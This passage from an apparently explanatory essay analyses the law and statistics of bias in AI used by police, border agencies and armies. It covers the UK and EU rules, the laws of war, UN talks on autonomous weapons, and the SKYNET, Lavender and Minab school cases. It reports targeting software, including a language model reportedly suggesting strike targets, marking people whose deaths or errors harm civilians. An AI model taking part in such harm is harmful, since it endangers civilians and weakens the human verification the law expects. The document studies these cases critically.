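If Parliament approves the plan, police forces will no longer be able to argue that no standard exists. But someone will have to decide what counts as passing a bias test, and the laboratory's results for the Essex cameras changed with the threshold and the size of the watchlist. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) and asked how technical standards would emerge and whether the watchdog would have enough money.

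### Immigration officers and people abroad

The equality duty is narrower at the border. The *Equality Act 2010* exempts officials exercising immigration functions from the need to advance equality of opportunity by age, religion or race (here meaning nationality or ethnic or national origins). Another exception lets ministers authorise officials to treat people differently on grounds of nationality or ethnic or national origin. These exceptions exist because a visa system could hardly promote equal opportunity between nationalities that the law itself treats unequally. Officials must still consider how to eliminate unlawful discrimination, so they still have a duty to look for bias in software.

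Immigration Enforcement, the Home Office branch that pursues immigration offenders, accepts this. It has planned live scans at a port used by ferries from Dublin, to find people who return despite a deportation order or are wanted for immigration crimes. Its *Equality Impact Assessment* considers each protected trait and adopts the threshold police use, at which an earlier laboratory test of the NEC software found no false positives in any group.

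The assessment treats a higher true positive rate as a possible disadvantage to older people, because officers are more likely to stop them, and a lower rate as a possible advantage to people with facial disfigurements. That is sensible for a watchlist of people to detain. But Immigration Enforcement says it will publish only totals, such as the number of people scanned and matched, with no data linked to protected traits. Outsiders will therefore have to rely on its staff to look for patterns in the false alerts. *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the agency's newer rules also cover watchlists, accuracy thresholds and cooperation with police.

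The largest gap in the British equality duty is that it does not cover a policy's effects on people living outside the country, as the UK Supreme Court held in *Marouf* (2023), a case about Palestinian refugees in Lebanon. The duty formally binds the armed forces, though not the intelligence agencies MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. The army must therefore consider bias when it buys face recognition for its bases in Britain, but the Act does not require it to consider bias against people it might target overseas.

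### The EU puts the duty on the maker

British law makes the police responsible for finding out whether a system is biased, whereas the EU's AI Act (2024) puts most of the work on the company that makes it. The Act classes many systems as high-risk, including remote face recognition, software that assesses whether someone will offend, and software that helps officials decide asylum and visa applications. The makers of these systems will have to examine their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, take steps to correct them, and document how accurate each system is for the groups on which it will be used. Public bodies will also have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using such a system. Under these rules, NEC would have had to share at least some of this information with South Wales Police.

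Like the British duty, the Act specifies neither a maximum gap between groups nor a fairness criterion. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027, largely because the technical standards were not ready. Until then, police remain subject to data protection law, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and judgments such as the one on passenger records.

The Act's bans have applied since February 2025. Authorities may not predict that someone will commit a crime using solely a profile or personality traits. Police may scan faces live in public only for a few purposes, such as finding missing people, preventing a terrorist attack or locating suspects in listed serious crimes, and they normally need permission from a judge or an independent authority. Maps such as PredPol's, which score places rather than people, probably fall outside both the prediction ban and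 the high-risk category.

Several safeguards in the EU's AI Act are weaker for policing, migration and border control. Two people must separately confirm a face match before anyone acts on it, unless the user is a police, border or asylum authority and the law treats that requirement as disproportionate. Makers must register high-risk systems in a public database, but entries about policing and migration go into a section the public cannot see. The Act as adopted also gave the EU's own large border systems, including ETIAS, until the end of 2030 to comply.

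The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Lawmakers explained in the preamble that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law is the more appropriate framework for the use of lethal force. The exclusion depends on how a system is used, not on who owns it, so the Act applies when police use a face-recognition drone borrowed from an army.

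The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation behind the European Convention, opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024. Its parties must respect equality and assess the risks of AI systems. The treaty covers ordinary police work but not national defence, which the organisation's 1949 statute excludes from its remit. It also lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, provided those activities still comply with international law, including human rights law.

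### American law asks about intent

In the United States, proof of a racial disparity is often not enough to win a discrimination claim, even in a death penalty case. Warren McCleskey, a black man sentenced to death in Georgia for killing a white police officer, relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases. After adjusting for many other factors, the study found that defendants accused of killing white victims were 4.3 times as likely to be sentenced to death as those accused of killing black victims. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court assumed that the study was valid but upheld the sentence 5–4, because the figures did not prove that anyone in his case had acted with a discriminatory purpose.

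A police department that buys a biased classifier without meaning to harm anyone is fairly safe from an equal protection claim. A border agency is even safer. In *United States v. Brignoni-Ponce* (1975), the Supreme Court held that looking Mexican could not by itself justify stopping a car near the border, but could count as one factor. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), it upheld a ban on entry by most citizens of several mainly Muslim countries after asking little more than whether the ban had a plausible security purpose.

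Until recently, federal agencies could fill part of the gap. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers bodies that receive federal money, including most police forces, and the Justice Department's regulations forbade these bodies to use methods with an unjustified disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop enforcing such rules as far as the law allows, and in December the Justice Department deleted the disparate-impact provisions from its Title VI regulations. The administration argues that disparate-impact liability treats any disparity between groups as discrimination, and so pushes organisations to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. That danger is real where a body can escape liability only by hitting a numerical target, but it is a poor reason not to measure error rates, since a police force can respond to a high rate of false matches by buying software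 that is more accurate for everyone.

The rules on federal agencies' own use of AI have changed in the same direction. A 2024 memorandum from the White House budget office required agencies to check whether systems that affect people's rights performed significantly worse for some demographic groups. Its replacement, from April 2025, dropped the specific instructions on algorithmic discrimination. It still requires testing and an impact assessment before an agency deploys a "high-impact" system, a category that includes many law enforcement uses. These remaining rules may have little effect. *Wired* reported in January 2026 that immigration authorities were already using the Mobile Fortify app, which they had classed as high-impact, although ICE had not yet completed the assessment.

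Neither memorandum covers national security systems. The US defense department adopted its own AI principles in February 2020, and under one of them, "equitable", it promised to take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias. The advisers who proposed the principle avoided the word "fair" because armed forces seek an unfair advantage over their enemies. In its new AI strategy of January 2026, the department said that diversity, equity and inclusion had no place there and called for models without ideological "tuning". A drone that mistakes farmers for fighters more often in one region than in another has a problem of accuracy, not ideology, so the old principle could remain in force alongside the new strategy. But officials will now find it harder to justify paying for tests of errors by ethnic group.

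Some states go further than the federal government. California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 lets defendants use the kind of statistical evidence that the Supreme Court held insufficient in McCleskey v. Kemp. A Washington State law passed the same year requires companies that supply face recognition to public agencies to allow independent tests for unfair differences in performance between groups.

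### Do the duties weaken as coercion grows?

Critics of the exclusions argue that the duty to measure bias is weakest where the state can do people the most harm.

| | Private employer | Police | Immigration authority | Armed forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Ban on discrimination, no general duty to test | Duty to make enquiries about bias | The same, with a narrower duty to promote equality | Duty applies at home, not to people living abroad |
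| EU AI Act | Maker must check for bias from December 2027 | The same, with less public disclosure | The same, with later dates for EU databases | Excluded if the use is exclusively military |
| US federal law | Liable for unjustified disparate impact | Liable for intentional discrimination | The same, with more deference from courts | Own principles, which courts do not enforce |

The claim that bias law is stricter for civilian users than for police fits the United States best. An employer there can still lose a private lawsuit over a hiring test with an unjustified disparate impact, whereas a police force using a classifier with the same disparity loses only if someone proves intent to discriminate. In Britain, the initial duty is stricter for the police, who must investigate possible bias, while a private bank has no general duty to do so. In the EU, the systems that recruiters and police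 forces use must pass largely the same checks.

In Europe, the degree of coercion also does not reliably show which duties apply. British police owe a fuller duty than visa officials, although locking up a citizen is usually worse than refusing a tourist a visa. Where the duties are weaker, the people affected are often foreigners, or live abroad, and cannot vote for the government that uses the system. A resident who suspects the local police of bias can complain to a councillor, go to the press or sue, but even after a fatal error by a foreign drone, a villager can do little of this.

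Some of the governments' reasons are stronger than others. Immigration law treats nationalities differently, so it is reasonable to exempt officials from a duty to promote equality between them. Secrecy can justify keeping a watchlist or a military system's error rates from the public, because an enemy could exploit them, but an inspector with security clearance could still see the figures. Measuring errors by ethnicity also requires recording people's ethnicity, which is dangerous if someone who wants to persecute them obtains the records. That is a reason to test on volunteers or samples, as the National Physical Laboratory does. The EU did not regulate its members' armies because of how powers are divided within the EU, but this division does not justify members leaving their own systems untested. The EU's other argument, that international law is the better framework for lethal force,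 depends on whether that law requires anyone to measure errors.

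## What does the law of war require of a targeting classifier?

The treaties on the conduct of war do not mention error rates or bias. Their main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which states adopted in 1977. The United States and Israel never joined the protocol, but most of its rules on attacks bind them as customary law, which arises from what states do out of a sense of legal obligation. The rules apply both to software that nominates targets for officers to approve and to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action.

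| Rule | What it requires of an attacker | Closest classifier measure |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only combatants, civilians taking direct part in hostilities, and military objectives | Precision, or a calibrated probability |
| Doubt | Treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt | The threshold |
| Precautions | Do everything feasible to verify targets and limit civilian harm | The precision gained from a further check |
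| Proportionality in attack | Don't attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive | The error in the forecast for that attack |
| Adverse distinction | Don't discriminate by race, sex, religion and similar traits | Comparisons between groups, if the rule covers attacks at all |

### Is this person a fighter?

In a war between states, soldiers are lawful targets because they belong to the armed forces. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. In a civil war nobody has formal combatant status, so attackers must judge people by what they do or by their function in an armed group.

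Suppose software looks for members of an armed group in two districts of 10,000 people each. In both districts, its true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 1%.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 200 | 50 |
| Fighters flagged | 180 | 45 |
| Civilians flagged | 98 | about 100 |
| Precision | 65% | 31% |

The error rates are equal across groups, but someone flagged in the south is more likely to be a civilian than a fighter. The principle of distinction concerns the person about to be attacked, so precision, the share of flagged people who are fighters, matters more here than the error rates. If the software gives scores, calibration matters too.

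Even a well-calibrated score may not establish a person's legal status, because developers cannot train software on that status directly. They use proxies, which can mean different things in different communities. Laura Bruun and Marta Bo's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (SIPRI, 2025) gives the example of prepaid phone cards. Suppose 80% of fighters use them, along with 10% of civilians in a city and 60% of civilian migrant workers. If 2% of each community are fighters, a city resident who uses a prepaid card has a 14% chance of being a fighter, but a migrant worker who uses one has only a 2.6% chance. Software that applies the city figure to these migrant workers will overstate their chance of being fighters about fivefold.

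Juliette François-Blouin describes a similar failure in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, a series from the US military academy at West Point. If most of the armed people in the training pictures are Middle Eastern men, the software may learn to recognize ethnicity and sex instead of weapons.

Buildings raise the same problem. A weapons depot is a military objective by its nature, but a house becomes one only through its use, which the attacker has to infer from people's movements. Experts at a February 2025 SIPRI workshop warned that software trained on unrepresentative data might mistake religious activity around a building for enemy activity.

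A person's status can also change within seconds. A fighter who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight is no longer a lawful target, whatever score the classifier gave him earlier. The workshop considered a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds something to attack) trained to spare anyone with raised arms. People surrender differently across cultures, and surrender is rare enough that the software would have few examples to learn from. The participants broadly agreed that a weapon not designed to recognize local forms of surrender could not lawfully attack people.

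### How much doubt is too much?

Article 50 of the protocol requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as homes and schools. If any doubt triggered the rule, it would forbid nearly every attack based on a classifier, because a well-calibrated score almost never reaches 100%.

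States have not read it so strictly. When Britain joined the protocol in 1998, it declared that the rule applies only to "substantial doubt" that remains after the commander has assessed the information, and does not override the commander's duty to protect his own troops. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wrote in its 2009 guidance on civilians who join the fighting that the standard cannot be as strict as in a criminal trial, but must reflect the certainty that attackers can reasonably achieve in the circumstances. In the *Galić* case (2003), about the siege of Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that nobody may attack a person unless it is reasonable to believe that the person is a combatant.

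The United States was long an outlier because, until 2023, the Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law presumes people to be civilians. Under the July 2023 revision, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. An officer who knows nothing about a person therefore has no ground to attack. The manual still sets no probability threshold and relies on the officer's good-faith judgement. A flag in the southern district is some evidence, since it raises the probability that a person is a fighter from 0.5% to 31%. But it can hardly rebut the presumption when the person is still more likely to be a civilian.

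Scholars disagree about whether the required certainty should vary with the circumstances. Geoffrey Corn, a former US Army lawyer, has proposed borrowing from the American law of police searches, where the information that officers need depends on the situation. Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss also defend a flexible standard of reasonableness, which takes account of what the attacker stands to gain and what harm a mistake would do. Adil Haque is more demanding, arguing that attackers need far more than a bare probability that they have the right person, because killing a civilian is much worse than sparing a combatant.

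The flexible standard is practical because a soldier under fire can't wait for the evidence that a drone crew could collect over a week. It also resembles the detention threshold that falls as a missed case becomes more harmful. But it lets the danger posed by fighters reduce the protection of people who may not be fighters. If an army regards one ethnic group's region as especially dangerous, the standard can justify attacks there at a lower probability that the target is a fighter, which puts innocent residents at greater risk because of what their neighbours do. The proportionality rule already covers weighing military advantage against civilian harm, so there is a good case for keeping most of that weighing out of the decision about who is a civilian.

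### A check that adds nothing

Even a score above the required threshold would not be enough to make an attack lawful. Article 57 requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to take constant care to spare civilians. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances. If officers can easily check a target further, they have to do so, even if the score is high.

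How much a check helps depends on whether it is independent of the flag. In the northern district, the software flags 180 fighters and 98 civilians. If a separate source, such as observation on the ground, confirms 90% of the flagged fighters as fighters but only 5% of the flagged civilians, 162 fighters and about 5 civilians remain, and precision rises from 65% to 97%. If an analyst instead reviews the same data the software used, and confirms 95% of the fighters and 80% of the civilians, precision rises only to 69%.

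In the second case a human has approved every target, yet 78 civilians are on the list. SIPRI reports concern that the speed of such software could reduce verification to "rubber stamping", a risk made worse by people's tendency to trust a computer's output. It suggests cross-checking against other sources, as in the first case. However, this independent check misses 18 of the fighters the software found, and a commander may object to that.

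The duty to take precautions is probably the rule that users of biased software are most likely to break. An attacker who reasonably but mistakenly takes a civilian for a fighter has not violated distinction. But SIPRI argues that users breach the duty to take precautions if they act on a flawed recommendation without considering possible bias or taking further steps to verify the target. Negligence may be enough, without proof that they meant harm. Collecting training data carelessly, for example only from Western media, could also fall short of the care required.

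In a shorter article for the ICRC's blog, Bruun and Bo conclude that measures against bias may be a legal obligation, not just good practice. They are less definite about what the obligation would involve. SIPRI leaves it to states to clarify whether verification must include deliberate checks for bias and how certain an attacker must be after using AI.

François-Blouin is stricter, arguing that precautions should reasonably rule out any targeting system known to have unwanted bias. This goes too far if it means bias of any size, since SIPRI considers it impossible to remove bias entirely, and soldiers are biased too. Suppose an army's present method leads it to attack 20 civilians by mistake in each of two communities, and new software would reduce the numbers to 5 in one and 10 in the other. The software would introduce an inequality but spare 25 people. A duty to minimize civilian harm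 favours using it, while error-rate parity favours the old method if the communities are the same size. The army would still have to reduce the number of mistaken attacks in the second community below 10 if it feasibly could.

### Civilians the software fails to see

*Proportionality in attack* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule has little in common with the proportionality test that British judges applied to face scans in Cardiff. Human rights law requires the state to justify the harm to the person it acts against, and it allows police to kill only when absolutely necessary. In the law of war, the death of a lawful target is not weighed against the military advantage, and civilian deaths make an attack disproportionate only if they are excessive. An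 army that kills three civilians while destroying a major headquarters may well have acted lawfully, but a police force that planned an operation expecting the same result would almost certainly have acted unlawfully.

Software can help commanders estimate how many civilians are near a target. SIPRI gives the example of inferring their presence from phone activity. Suppose the software was trained on data from a city with eight active phones for every ten people. Two buildings near possible targets each house 40 civilians. The first has 32 phones, so the software correctly estimates 40 people. The second houses poorer families with only 12 phones, so it estimates 15. A commander who would call off an attack expected to kill 40 people might approve the one near the second building because it is expected to kill 15.

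Here the software looks for civilians, and a person benefits from being found, as a good borrower benefits from getting a loan. Equal true positive rates therefore again mean what they did in lending. If a camera system detects 95% of civilians on foot but only 60% of those in wheelchairs, wheelchair users get less protection. SIPRI cites figures suggesting that the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16% in peacetime to 30% during a conflict, so a system that worked adequately before a war may miss more people as the war goes on.

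Bruun and Bo argue that constant care requires an army to consider differences in sex, age, ethnicity and disability so that every group receives equal protection. This is close to a demand for equal true positive rates, but the law requires an army to find as many of the civilians as it feasibly can. Software that found only 60% of the civilians in each group would have equal rates but protect people on foot less than before.

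Averages across groups also cannot show whether a particular attack was proportionate. Two attacks expected to kill 10 civilians each have the same average as one expected to kill none and one expected to kill 20, but the attack expected to kill 20 might be excessive even if the others are not. Unequal totals do not prove a violation either. If the enemy puts its headquarters in a minority's district, lawful attacks may kill more civilians from that minority than from any other group.

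The totals help determine what a commander should have known. The law judges an attack by what a reasonable commander could have expected at the time, so an error nobody could have foreseen does not make it unlawful. But if ten attacks in poor districts have each killed more people than the software predicted, the next underestimate there is foreseeable. An army that never compares predicted with actual deaths in each district has a weak claim to have taken constant care.

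### Judgement and measurement

Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, warns that such software may lead commanders to substitute numbers for the judgement that proportionality requires. Expected deaths can be expressed as a number, but military advantage has no unit, and the law gives no formula for weighing one against the other. A commander who sees "15" on a screen may compare it with a fixed limit without considering what the attack is meant to achieve.

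Even the Yugoslavia tribunal struggled to turn the law into a numerical threshold. In 2011, the judges at the trial of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina treated shells that landed more than 200 metres from a military target as evidence of an unlawful attack on civilians. In 2012, the appeals judges found that nobody had explained the basis for the 200-metre limit and acquitted him.

Unaided judgement can be biased. François-Blouin cites a 2009 American study in which cadets identified guns faster and more accurately after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing. If commanders have similar associations, removing the numbers would leave the bias in place and take away the means of noticing it. Dorsey's warning is therefore more persuasive against letting a score decide an attack than against measuring errors over many attacks.

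Statistics have a clearer place when the issue is whether to use a weapon at all. The protocol prohibits weapons that attackers cannot direct at a specific military objective, and it requires states to review the legality of new weapons before using them. In the *Martić* case (2007), the tribunal held that rockets fired at Zagreb from close to the limit of their range were too inaccurate to hit specific targets, so using them against a densely populated city was indiscriminate. Reviewers of a targeting classifier could consider its error rates in the same way, including whether they are unacceptable for one part of the population. They would still have to decide what is unacceptable, because the protocol does not specify it.

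### Does any rule require equal treatment?

The law of war comes closest to addressing bias directly in its ban on *adverse distinction*, its term for discrimination on grounds such as race, religion, sex or political opinion. The ban clearly protects people under an army's control. A camp commander may not deprive prisoners of food because of their sexual orientation, and SIPRI argues that serving everyone the same meal can also violate the rule if some prisoners' religion forbids them to eat it. Some states and experts think the ban also governs the choice of targets, but this is disputed, and most states have not taken a position.

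The treaties give some support to both sides. Most of the provisions on adverse distinction concern the wounded, prisoners, and civilians under enemy control, which suggests a rule about treatment in custody. But Article 13 of the Fourth Geneva Convention extends one part of that treaty to the whole population of the countries at war "without any adverse distinction", and that part includes the ban on attacking civilian hospitals. This suggests that the rule also covers at least some attacks, but it isn't conclusive, because an army that bombed only one ethnic group's hospitals would break the ban even without that clause.

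The dispute matters most when each attack is lawful on its own. Suppose an army requires 95% certainty before attacking in one ethnic group's villages and 99% in another's, and a court would accept either figure. The difference would not violate the principle of distinction, but it could violate a ban on adverse distinction in targeting. SIPRI argues that even if the ban does not apply, the duty of constant care requires armies to prevent discriminatory effects. The difference might therefore be unlawful either way, because an army that achieves 99% in one place would struggle to explain why that is not feasible in the other.

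If the ban applied to targeting, it would not require equal error rates across groups. Under SIPRI's test, which comes from human rights law, a distinction is arbitrary when people fare worse than others in a relevantly similar situation because of a characteristic such as race, sex or age, without an objective and reasonable justification. As in British discrimination law, a gap in error rates would be a reason to ask for that justification, which an army might be able to give.

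Sex is the hardest trait to judge, because most fighters are men. François-Blouin discusses the category "military-age men", which some defence and intelligence agencies have used in drone strikes. She reports research finding that American forces had a lower threshold for killing men than women by drone under both George W. Bush and Barack Obama. If 2% of the adults in an area are fighters, all of them men, and half of the adults are men, then a man there has a 4% chance of being a fighter. That is accurate evidence, but far too weak to justify an attack. A calibrated score could include sex along with everything else known about the person, but lowering the threshold for men as well would count their sex twice.

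SIPRI notes that the law does not expressly forbid attackers from using such traits to identify combatants, and that some experts think it gives armies broad discretion over target profiles. Others think generalized profiles are hard to reconcile with the duty to judge each person individually. SIPRI considers a criterion unlawful, whatever discretion armies have, if it is unreasonable and leads to foreseeable, systematic errors. This would rule out treating every man in an area as a fighter, but it would not rule out giving sex a small weight in a score.

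### Bias in the UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Nine of them, including Austria, Canada, Germany and Mexico, jointly expressed concern that systems based on data "reproduce existing inequalities". Britain has warned that biased algorithms or skewed data could produce discriminatory outcomes, and Ireland wants future rules to include positive obligations on bias.

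The expert group's December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), included a short paragraph recommending that states adopt measures to prevent or reduce unintended bias "as much as possible", whether the bias comes from the data or from elsewhere. The draft did not specify which groups to compare, which error to measure or what gap would be acceptable, and it said that states should take these measures "in addition to their legal obligations".

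That phrase could make the paragraph weaker than existing law. If Bruun and Bo are right, the duty to take precautions already requires some measures against bias, but a reader of the draft might conclude that these measures are optional. In March, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, asked the group to delete the phrase (*Box IV*, 2026).

The legal scholar Keketso Kgomosotho has raised a related concern, that talk of "bias mitigation" may dilute legal terms with a settled meaning. States must not discriminate, and courts have long experience in deciding when a difference in treatment is justified, but nobody can say when engineers have reduced bias enough. The concern seems well founded for a text that asks states only to mitigate bias "as much as possible". Still, using the term "discrimination" wouldn't settle the law on targeting as long as states haven't agreed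 that the ban on adverse distinction covers it.

The December draft also recommended that states confine autonomous weapons to a defined area and restrict them to military objects, which might do more for civilians than its paragraph on bias. Most of the experts SIPRI consulted wanted a similar limit, because software that attacks only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, does not have to interpret how people look or behave. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, urged states to keep the references to bias and extend the prohibitions to autonomous weapons that target people.

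Two days later, Armenia welcomed the fact that a revised draft had kept safeguards on reliability and bias, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The following week, at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and the deletion of important paragraphs, and Russia said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, though it did not fully reflect the progress made.

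The review conference in November did not start those negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" and that states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, weakened the agreement and left open whether any future measures would be binding. The ICRC (2026) said it regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. At the end of 2026, armies must still work out how much bias their targeting software may lawfully have from rules written in 1977.

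## Can the fairness of military targeting be measured?

An army needs error rates for different groups of civilians to measure how biased its targeting software is, and no army is known to have published such rates. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists 15 deployed systems, including Russia's Lancet, a drone that reportedly uses AI to find targets in Ukraine. Outsiders know how such systems perform mostly from leaks, anonymous interviews and investigations of particular strikes. The two best-known error figures come from an American program in Pakistan and an Israeli one in Gaza.

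### SKYNET and the seven couriers

Leaked slides from the US National Security Agency, published in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), describe a 2012 search for couriers who carried messages for al-Qaeda's leaders. The agency had records of about 55 million phones in Pakistan and knew seven that belonged to couriers. Its analysts trained a classifier on six of the seven, using 80 measures of how people travelled and used their phones, and checked whether it could pick out the seventh from 100,000 random phones. They repeated the process, leaving out each of the seven in turn.

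At a threshold that missed half of the couriers, the false positive rate was 0.18%. The analysts then added training data from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", which cut the rate to 0.008%. The slides don't give the number of couriers in Pakistan, so the last two rows of the table use an assumed number.

| | First version | With more training data |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.18% | 0.008% |
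| False alarms among 55 million phones | 99,000 | 4,400 |
| Precision if 100 phones belong to couriers | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| Precision if 1,000 phones do | 0.5% | 10% |

Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* gives 99,000, but the analysts ended up with the lower rate. Both rates are uncertain because they are based on so few phones. Finding three or four phones out of seven is compatible with a true positive rate from about 10% to 90%, and 0.008% of 100,000 is only eight phones.

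The analysts also ran the classifier on all 55 million phones. Of the 500 with the highest scores, 21 were already under surveillance, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. This result is encouraging, but being under surveillance doesn't make someone a courier. Among phones that had been to Peshawar and Lahore, the highest-scoring one probably belonged to Ahmed Zaidan, a journalist for Al Jazeera. A reporter who travels to interview militants moves much as a courier does. Aid workers and lorry drivers might also have far higher false positive rates than the average phone user, and an overall rate would not show this.

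Experts disagreed about how much this mattered. SC Magazine reports that Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, thought the algorithm was good but the training data was unrepresentative and the validation was inadequate. Jim Treinen, of the security company ProtectWise, thought the program probably had an advisory role, with human analysts making the final decisions, "or at least I would hope so".

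The slides support Treinen more than the headlines about thousands of innocent deaths. They describe a search for phones worth watching and do not mention strikes. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", but that doesn't show that SKYNET was used to choose the people killed. SKYNET's purpose matters because a precision of 1.1% may be good enough for choosing phones to examine more closely, but it would be acceptable for an attack only if sparing a courier were at least 88 times as bad as killing someone who isn't one.

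### What is Lavender's 10% a rate of?

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. The article, archived in the AI Incident Database as *Lavender* (2024), describes software that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it marked 37,000 people. The officers said that about two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers act on the list without examining the evidence behind each name.

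Israel's army, the IDF, told *The Guardian* that Lavender was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and that analysts had to verify every target independently. It also said that it used no AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. That denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), he described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. The evidence about how carefully officers checked the names comes instead from anonymous officers, and Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army used the tools.

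If the officers are right, the 10% is the share of marked people who were marked wrongly. This is 100% minus the precision, and it is easy to mistake for the false positive rate. If 3,700 of the 37,000 marked people were mistakes, the false positive rate was about 0.16% among Gaza's 2.3 million residents, close to SKYNET's first figure. Among the roughly 600,000 adult men it was about 0.65%, assuming that everyone marked was an adult man. An army could truthfully report any of these three figures.

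Even as a measure of precision, the figure is uncertain:

- Thirty mistakes in a sample of 300 would be compatible with a true share of about 7% to 14%.
- The officers said that the army lowered the threshold on days when it ran short of targets. Suppose a strict threshold marks 10,000 people, 10% of them wrongly, and a looser one adds 27,000 more, 30% of them wrongly. A quarter of the full list is then wrong.
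- The check was for affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's police and civil defence. One source said that the training data included civil defence workers. If a fifth of the "correct" names were civilian employees, only 72% of the people on the list were fighters.

The figure also leaves out most of the civilians at risk. According to the officers, the army bombed many of the marked men at home and for a time accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The IDF denies making such assessments by category. Suppose 100 attacks each kill the marked man and five relatives. At an error rate of 10%, 10 of the 510 civilians killed are the classifier's false positives. The other 500 were never flagged, so their deaths would not affect any fairness criterion for classifiers.

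Nobody has published Lavender's true positive rate or any comparison between groups, but the officers' account implies a disparity between men and women. They said the only check on junior targets was whether the person was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. That check would catch every woman wrongly marked as a target but would not catch any wrongly marked men. Emelie Andersin, in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, argues that such a check could never satisfy the rule of distinction.

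### The school in Minab

The American and Israeli war against Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, has produced more reporting but no error rates. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days with the help of the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and helps commanders choose targets and weapons. On the first day, American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

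In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former officials and others who blamed analysts for missing changes in satellite images and public information about the school. In September, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarized a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed old intelligence, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest, because software can recommend a school that people have left in the records as part of a military base.

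An audit would also miss this kind of mistake. If testers had compared Maven's recommendations with the military's own target records, they would have counted the school as a true positive. Crime forecasts that fit biased arrest records have the same problem.

A single disaster also cannot show how often the system is wrong. If 1% of the 13,000 targets were mistakes, that would be 130 mistakes, and most would have attracted far less attention than a strike on a school full of children. The White House maintained that every target was legitimate, while reporters found destroyed civilian buildings. Maven's basic workings are also in dispute. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude, the language model that Anthropic supplied for Maven, did not directly create targets. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

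### When every dead man counts as a fighter

The United States had trouble counting its targeting mistakes long before it used language models. In a *signature strike*, the attacker chooses targets by their behaviour, such as travelling in an armed convoy, without knowing who they are. The Jordan Times' *Killer algorithms*, an opinion article, argues without direct evidence that software which sifts phone and other signals data probably prompted many such strikes in Yemen. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted between 2,438 and 3,942 deaths from 413 American drone strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to early 2015. Fewer than 4% of the dead had been identified as members of al-Qaeda.

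In 2012, American officials told reporters that the government counted every man of military age in a strike zone as a combatant unless intelligence proved him innocent after his death. The government said in 2016 that it did not treat all such men as combatants. If anyone did apply the rule, it would have made a fairness audit meaningless, because the records would have counted civilian men as combatants by default.

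| | True status | Status in the records |
|---|---|---|
| 100 men | 60 fighters, 40 civilians | 100 fighters |
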